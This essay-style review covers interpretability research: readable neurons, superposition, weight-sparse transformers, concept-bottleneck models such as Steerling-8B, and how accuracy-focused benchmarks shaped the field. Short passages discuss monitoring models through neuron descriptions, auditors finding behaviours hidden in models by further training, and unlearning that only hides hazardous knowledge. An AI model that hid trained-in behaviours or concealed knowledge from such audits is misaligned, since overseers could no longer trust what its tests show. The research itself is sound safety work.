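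The last result is impressive, because a description that merely fitted the known examples would probably not produce a stronger one. The detection score is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of the passages where it does and 5 percent of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be right. A developer would need much better accuracy to monitor a model with the description.

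### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output.

One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name, but the only effect of its output is to add "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

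Making a model get a fact wrong, by contrast, usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled it. The word network of 1986 spread its knowledge in a similar way. Distributed representations can therefore make a model harder to control even when its neurons are readable. An engineer who wants to remove one fact has to alter many neurons, and some probably help with other facts too.

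### Larger models use more neurons at once

Goodfire's measurements of how many neurons matter came from a single model. The group inneratom-ai repeated the central experiment on 23 open models, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, describe. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and counted how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, the share of neurons fell with size. In Google's Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply:

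| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from how it was measured. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise allows it less absolute error, and its last gains in accuracy presumably depend on many rarely used details. Still, explaining most of what the largest Gemma 3 does with one token means accounting for 286,000 activations, however easy each one may be to interpret.

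The group also qualified Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they also kept every neuron in a shared expert that runs on all tokens. Counting that expert, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. A rule that ranks all the neurons together needs to keep 12 percent to stay within the same loss.

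Expert neurons may also look selective partly because each receives only a narrow range of tokens from the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. In Goodfire's model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so this result may not hold there.

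### Where the compression may have gone

Readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where space is short. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, all the neurons write to a list of only 4,096 numbers per token, which makes 112 neurons for every number. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. As further evidence against superposition in MLP neurons, she cites a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

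Crowding in the residual stream makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret. In the two-neuron example, the directions for French and law overlapped by −0.5. In the weights, French therefore appears to suppress law, but the directions overlap only because there was no room to separate them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such accidental connections, which can be large even between features that never occur together. Researchers at Anthropic had already seen that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model to find out which connections affect the output and whether that effect helps, since removing the accidental ones might leave a simpler circuit.

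The findings about MLP neurons do not cover attention blocks, which move information between tokens. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP blocks as already fairly tractable, but expects different methods to work best for attention and for the residual stream.

### From readable neurons to an understood model

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiasm online and sharp criticism from some researchers. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internal workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that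 some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The November papers, which appeared after Potts made his comment, give the hunch considerable support but do much less to answer Hilton. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, so labeling them all would take 1.3 million entries. There are also around 870 billion pairs in which one neuron could influence another in a later layer. Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because explaining how a model reaches a decision takes more than naming its parts. Similarly, engineers at DEC could read every rule in XCON but still couldn't predict what an edit would do.

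Safety work also needs explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, such as gibberish, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A useful explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The point applies especially to weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues describe less precisely. Switching them all off has little effect on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a rare behaviour that depends on them.

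A label may also fail to predict what happens when someone turns a feature up or down. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that steer towards one task each but towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so a model's own neurons may behave more regularly. But a neuron also adds a vector to the residual stream, so his results are a reason to test every change instead of trusting the label.

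In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything new. The neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training.

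Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Readable neurons were useful here because a test of the model's answers alone could have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone. Removing the knowledge is still an unsolved problem, probably in part because each fact involves many neurons.

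## Networks designed to be readable, and what the design costs

Developers trained most of the networks discussed so far only to do a task well, so any readability those networks have is a by-product. Other researchers have made readability a goal of training. Their networks are the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if the whole field had done the same, because they show how readable a network can become and how much ability it loses or how much more computing power it needs as a result.

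### Separating the factors behind the data

In 2013 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that a good representation should separate the factors that vary in the data, such as an object's shape, its position and the lighting. Researchers call this disentanglement. If each factor had its own unit, people could read a factor from its unit and change it without disturbing the others. Many hoped networks could find the factors from unlabelled data.

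In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose pictures of discs vary in size s and brightness b, and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define two other quantities:

u = (s + b)/√2

v = (s − b)/√2

Like s and b, u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve, and s and b can be calculated from them. A network that represents u and v can therefore account for the pictures just as well as one that represents size and brightness, even though each of its units mixes the two. No number of unlabelled pictures can show which pair is right. The proof covers independent factors in general, using more complicated mixtures than the sum and the difference.

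The online essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* concludes that developers have to build in readable structure deliberately, which I think goes slightly too far. The proof shows that readable structure isn't guaranteed in a learner with no built-in assumptions, but every real network has some, such as an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. That may be why many neurons in ordinary networks turned out to be readable even though nobody designed them to be.

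### Concept bottlenecks and SoLU

Developers can also label the concepts a network should use. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which first predict these concepts and then calculate the answer from them alone. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use them to identify the species. A person who notices a wrong wing colour can correct it and see how the answer changes.

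A concept's score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the wing-colour score should be 1 for every brown-winged bird, but the network gives sparrows 0.90 and wrens 0.95. A person would read both scores as "brown", but the rest of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Koh's group dealt with it. They trained the part that chooses the answer on the correct concept labels instead of the predicted scores, so it could not learn to use such differences. That part then has only the named concepts to work with, and these are rarely enough for a hard task.

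In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried to get readable neurons without labels by changing the activation function. In their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the neurons of a layer compete. If neuron i has the input sum xᵢ, its activation is

xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The SoLU activation function weakens a feature that is spread over several neurons. If one of four neurons has an input of 4 and the others have 1, the strong one keeps about 3.5 and the others drop to about 0.04. If all four have an input of 4, each drops to 1. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without making the models worse at language. But Anthropic researchers also found some evidence that SoLU made certain features easier to read by hiding others more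 deeply.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Even when neurons are readable, the connections between them can be hard to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to simplify these connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights kept fell gradually during training, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

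To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task, which showed that the model depended on it.

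One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections in total. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and takes a high average to mean the list is nested. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 10. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is much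 better evidence of understanding a circuit than giving it a plausible label, and a safety team would want a readable model to make such predictions possible.

Gao and colleagues also used a sparse model to steer an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, which should have made the model end a "return" line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and they call the results preliminary. They suggest deception and refusal as future targets but do not show that the method can steer behavior that complex.

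A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as an ordinary model of similar ability. This is partly because current chips multiply full matrices efficiently but gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the gap but think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards.

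Within that range, making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, though the extra width takes more computing power. Even the small models were only partly readable. Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In circuits for harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several neurons.

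### Testing one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues started from a task and looked for the circuit that performs it, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim started from single weights and studied when each one affects the model's predictions. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate run, only where it did not.

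Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, so the rule accounts for 90 percent of the weight's effect. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise only to 0.0009, so 10 percent of the effect lies outside the rule. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 percent of the effect, leave no more than 25 percent outside, and apply to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test required this to hold reliably across ten fresh samples of text:

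| Model | Training | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | Ordinary | 0.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two story models, because they share an architecture. In that comparison, sparse training increased the share of readable weights about sixfold. Still, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Some failures may be harmless, because a weight can need a longer description or have an effect too small to measure. Roughly a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, and someone who wants to edit the weight also has to know what it does in those cases.

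### Steerling-8B

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues built most of the network as an ordinary transformer and put a readable layer just before the output. Guide Labs offers the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that readable models can compete.

They first needed a list of concepts. They built a system that drew up more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. During training, Steerling-8B learns to predict which concepts appear in each passage. It also splits its last list of activations, h, into three parts:

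h = k + u + ε

Each concept has its own direction. The model multiplies each named concept's direction by how active the concept is and adds the results to get k. It computes u the same way from about three times as many unnamed concepts, which it learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is the part of h that k and u don't account for.

The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the activations in h, so it splits in the same way. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 4.0:

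| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Football (named concept) | 2.1 |
| Match reports (named concept) | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.9 |
| Leftover | 0.4 |

An engineer knows in advance that removing the contribution of football will lower the score to exactly 1.9. No other method discussed so far gives such an exact prediction for a large language model.

But the table explains only the last step of the prediction. The transformer underneath calculates h in the usual way, and the table does not show why the model treated football as relevant. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not make every neuron or attention head understandable. Because the leftover makes up any difference, the three parts always add up to the original h, so the layer itself does not stop the model from using information that has no name. Training discourages this by randomly dropping parts of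 the leftover and by penalising overlap between named and unnamed concepts.

By Madsen and colleagues' measure, named and unnamed concepts together supply about 88 percent of the scores. In the example, they supply 90 percent of the score for "goal", but named concepts alone supply only 68 percent. Most of the names also describe what a text is about, which may do little to help someone who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its user.

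Automatic labels can be wrong, too. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that researchers often use to label images. The models had to pick the redder picture from each pair. All three made many mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answers when the pictures swapped places. None of these models labelled Steerling-8B's training text, but the test shows that a concept with a familiar name may not have its usual meaning.

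A user steers Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to the network's activations or subtracting it. At first, this made the text less fluent, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised its steering score from 1.02 to 1.15. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines fluency with how clearly the text expresses the concept. Naming the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 on the earlier version. The readable layer therefore did not make steering clearly better than plain instructions, and steering was unreliable without the further training.

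### The price of Steerling's readable layer

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| Trained to follow instructions, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

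The base version trails the average by about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent that Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but the instruction-following version trails by 26 percent. Neither gap isolates the effect of readability on performance, because the models also differ in data, design and computing power. Isolating it at this scale would require training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, and Madsen and colleagues do not report one.

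In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer on the same data, across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer caused a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with scale, rather than a growing penalty. One reason is that the layer makes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89 percent of a network with 10 million parameters to 4 percent of Steerling-8B.

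This is the best evidence so far that a large language model can have a readable part with only a modest penalty. The conclusion is less certain for models much larger than Steerling-8B, because the estimates have wide margins of error and Steerling-8B did slightly worse than predicted from the small models. The calculation also leaves out the work of labelling a trillion tokens.

### Does the computation move elsewhere?

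A common objection to all these designs is that people have to guess in advance what readable computation looks like. Weak training pressure towards that guess leaves the network nearly as hard to read as before, while strong pressure makes the network lose ability or move its actual computation to places where the pressure doesn't apply. A commenter in the online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that the pressure goes into the parts that people don't know about or don't fully understand.

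Barbiero and colleagues' experiments with small language models test this fairly directly. They trained an ordinary model and several readable ones on simple stories, using 623 concepts, and compared their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. They also measured how much the predictions changed when someone changed a concept:

| Design | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
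|---|---|---|
| Named concepts only | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | Strongest |
| Concepts plus an unrestricted leftover | Much closer to the ordinary model's | About a third as strong |
| Concepts plus a leftover that cannot influence how the concepts train | Lowest of the readable models | About two thirds as strong |

The network regained most of its fluency by using the unrestricted leftover part to bypass the concepts, which is consistent with the objection. In the last design, the concept part learns only from its own errors, and the leftover part learns to supply what the concepts miss. This made the network rely much more on the concepts.

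Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. I don't think their results support so strong a claim. When they switched off the leftover, the part of their best design that people cannot read, the design's perplexity became about as bad as that of the model with named concepts only, so most of its fluency came from the leftover.

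They also tested Steerling-8B. About 500 of its named concepts accounted for nearly all the ways its predictions respond to small changes in the input. This offers limited reassurance, because the model calculates its concept scores from the same activations as its predictions, and enough scores taken together will track almost anything in those activations, whether or not it has a name. Barbiero also gave the Steerling team feedback on its paper, so the test is not fully independent.

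Steerling-8B's named and unnamed concepts were hard to keep separate during training. Late in the main training run, the overlap between them rose sharply when the model received fewer correct labels and had to rely more on its own predictions. A revised penalty reduced the overlap, but it rose again when the model learned to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues have not yet tried reinforcement learning, which could disturb the concepts further if the model got higher rewards by using them differently.

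Weight-sparse transformers limit the number of nonzero weights throughout the network, so computation is less able to shift into an unconstrained part. For these models, the objection to readable designs is right mainly about the loss of efficiency. It is less convincing about the need to guess correctly what makes a computation readable, because even a crude guess, forcing most weights to zero, produced circuits that let people predict a model's mistakes. It is not known whether this would also work in a model that can plan or write long programs, because the largest sparse models that stayed readable can do neither.

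## Benchmarks: how ranking systems by accuracy shaped what was built

Networks designed to be readable usually need more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy. Whether researchers are willing to use the extra power depends partly on how they judge one another's work. Since the late 1980s they have increasingly judged it by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks measure only how often a system is right.

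### From a speech contest to ImageNet

A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, a rule for turning a system's answers into one number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the "common task framework" of the 1980s. Organisers publish training examples with the correct answers, and competing teams use them to build systems for the same task. A referee then scores every system on test examples that the teams have not seen, so that no system can get a perfect score by memorising them.

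Earlier AI research had no shared benchmark for ranking systems. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that DARPA gave out money without requiring results, and that people judged demonstrations by how surprising they were. By the mid-1980s many projects had disappointed their funders. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews, archives and publication records, describes what DARPA did next. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from new recordings would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

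Charles Wayne of DARPA ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a speech recogniser built on hand-written rules. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from data how probable each sequence of sounds is. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, and a year later it won decisively. Hidden Markov models became the core of traditional speech recognisers, which used phonemes and pronunciation dictionaries that people could read, so the early contests did not simply favour unreadable systems.

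The method spread to translation, text search and computer vision. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Over time, according to Koch and Peterson, beating the best existing score became nearly a requirement for publishing at the main machine learning conferences.

ImageNet was by far the largest labelled image collection that academic researchers had used, with about 1.3 million photographs in its competition version. In the 2012 competition, each system had five guesses at the object in each picture. AlexNet failed to guess the correct label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its design closely resembled a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and its developers could train a network of that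 size because they used graphics processors. Many researchers concluded that larger networks and datasets would keep raising scores, and scores did keep rising with size for the next decade.

### Why a small gain outweighs readability

Suppose two teams submit image recognisers. Engineers can find out why system A makes most of its mistakes, but they can rarely do this for system B. A referee who cared about both accuracy and readability could rate readability r from 0 to 10 and rank the systems by

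score = accuracy + λ · r

where λ is the number of percentage points of accuracy that one point of readability is worth.

| System | Accuracy | Readability | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 8 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| B | 90.4 | 2 | 90.4 | 90.6 |

An ordinary leaderboard sets λ to zero, so B wins. It would still win if its lead were only a hundredth of a point and nobody could understand any part of it. With λ at 0.1, A wins, and B would need a lead of more than 0.6 points to beat it.

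Losses in readability can add up because teams usually start from the current winner. If researchers give up one point of readability for 0.2 points of accuracy in each of ten rounds, they end with a system that is 2 points more accurate but that nobody can read. Some of the accuracy gains may also be due to chance. On 10,000 test images, B's lead of 0.4 points is 40 more correct answers. If the two systems split 600 of the images, with only one of them right on each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

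This matters only when accuracy and readability conflict, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often match the accuracy of complex ones. Readability can also raise a score indirectly, by helping engineers find and fix mistakes. But finding a fault that never shows up in the test set doesn't improve a system's leaderboard score.

### Evidence that researchers followed the scores

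Koch and Peterson tracked five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers published at 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks surged from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* recounts how LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the ICLR conference in 2013 specifically for deep learning. Koch and Peterson's count leaves out ICLR, so it probably understates the surge.

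A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson in an interview that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed some improvement, while nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. Researchers also changed how they reported results. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which made it worthwhile to design methods that learned from little data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots.

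Interviews can reveal motives, but people recalling decisions made decades ago know which side won, and that may affect what they remember. Publication counts can show when the shift happened but not why, because faster processors, larger datasets and money from technology companies arrived at about the same time. Benchmarks alone cannot explain why neural networks took over, because benchmarks had been spreading for 25 years before 2012, and decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines all had periods of success during those years. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks created the conditions for the shift, and that neural networks then overtook their rivals because they gained more from graphics processors and large datasets.

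The field's growth may also have increased its reliance on scores. Some researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* saw benchmarks as a way to track progress once the field had grown too large to do so through personal contacts.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, estimated that researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on the same datasets between 2015 and 2020. They analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and measured the concentration in each task with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. The median in 2020 was 0.60, which is the coefficient for a task with five datasets that appear in 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 papers. After adjusting for the size and age of each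 task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.11 over that period. The rise was smaller and less certain for language tasks.

These figures show that researchers increasingly competed on the same tests, but not how this affected the systems they built, because a field could concentrate on one dataset and still try many kinds of model. The data also start three years after AlexNet, so they can't show whether concentration helped deep learning become dominant.

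*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers argue for their own work. Six researchers labelled over 3,500 sentences from 100 highly cited papers, published at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-six percent of the papers presented performance as a virtue, 89 percent generalisation (success on new data) and 84 percent efficiency. Interpretability was not among the six most common values. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work might have negative effects.

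Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, so their percentages describe work the field admired rather than typical research. Authors also write to please reviewers, which makes the papers good evidence of what they expected reviewers to reward. The study cannot show whether benchmarks created those expectations. It also doesn't include rejected papers, so it cannot show how many readable but slightly less accurate systems reviewers turned away. No study described here has counted those systems, although such a count would be the most direct evidence for the selection mechanism.

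### High scores from the wrong rule

A good score can also give people false confidence that they know what a system has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on a standard benchmark but fails under harder conditions. A network may recognise cows in meadows but miss one on a beach because it has partly learned to detect grass.

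"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original test, since the moons were smaller. A high score on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data therefore can't show whether a network learned the intended rule or one of these others.

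A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays made a similar mistake. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but worse than expected on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal marker visible in the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Suppose 80 percent of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and 5 percent of another's do, and each hospital supplies half of the test set. A system that labels every scan from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every scan from the second "healthy" is right 87.5 percent of the time without using any information about the lungs.

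Shortcuts weaken control because the developer does not know which conditions the system's success depends on. Geirhos and colleagues link them partly to end-to-end training, which lets a network use any feature that separates the examples. Larger datasets do not reliably remove the problem, since most photographs of cows would still show them on grass. Changing the network's design sometimes does. A convolutional network, for example, could not have used the position of the stars and moons, because it applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture. Examining a network's internal workings can also help. Gao and colleagues did this to predict the mistakes their code model would make with brackets.

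### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two networks with the same design, training data and score often have different faults. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many systems that score equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

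A model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Two quite different diseases can therefore look the same at first:

| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
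| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Both versions fit the data from the first weeks equally well. A program that adjusts β and D to match the data will end up with one or the other depending on its starting values, and its forecast of the peak can be wrong by a factor of almost seven.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and the order of the training examples. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network called BiT, which shared their early training and differed only in the final stage. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points:

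| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed from one another about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would handle corrupted ones. The larger network was far more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed much more on the difficult images than on the ordinary ones.

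The same thing happened with a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten copies performed about equally on the standard test but varied more on images from a type of camera not in the training data. In a language task, 100 versions of a model identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0 to 96.5 percent accuracy. But some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

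This is a problem for control because a developer can retrain a system with the same code and data, get the same score, and unknowingly release something that behaves differently. The fix also depends on the cause. If the training data favour a shortcut, every copy will probably learn it, and the developer has to change the data. If the copies differ, some may already behave well, and the developer needs a way to tell which. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests of the behaviour that matters in use, and their results suggest that developers can choose a better-behaved copy without necessarily accepting a lower score on the ordinary benchmark. Stress tests are benchmarks too, so this supports using more and different benchmarks rather than giving them up.

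### How hardware affected the rankings

In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Graphics processors, originally designed for video games, do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of such multiplications. Methods that work through many different branches or rules in sequence gain much less from these chips.

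Suppose two methods are equally accurate, and each gains 2 points from every tenfold increase in computing. A new chip runs one of them 50 times faster and the other no faster. For the same money and time, the first method now scores about 3.4 points higher (2 × log₁₀ 50). The benchmark scores don't show that this lead came from the chip and not from an improvement to the method.

The hardware that happened to be available had earlier held neural networks back. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that researchers had tried neural machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems led the field for many years. Neural systems quickly became competitive once they had enough data and computing power and better training methods.

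Readable designs may now be in a similar position. Weight-sparse transformers are very inefficient, partly because they run on chips that suit ordinary networks. Better chips for sparse networks would help, but companies have little reason to design them while ordinary networks score highest on benchmarks. The comparison with translation is imperfect, because Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever fully catch up.

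### What critics proposed

The statistician Leo Breiman described the conflict between accuracy and interpretability in 2001, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, and favored accuracy. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F. He still recommended the forests when they predicted better, because a model that predicts poorly may give a clear but wrong picture of the world. He proposed finding an accurate model first and then studying it, for instance by scrambling one input to see how much worse the predictions get. He also warned that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which anticipated D'Amour and colleagues' results.

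Many scientists have since moved in the direction Breiman wanted. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four broad areas of science it covers. Work using linear and logistic regression, whose few coefficients people can read directly, has stagnated or grown more slowly than the fields it belongs to. These trends don't show whether scientists now understand their subjects less well.

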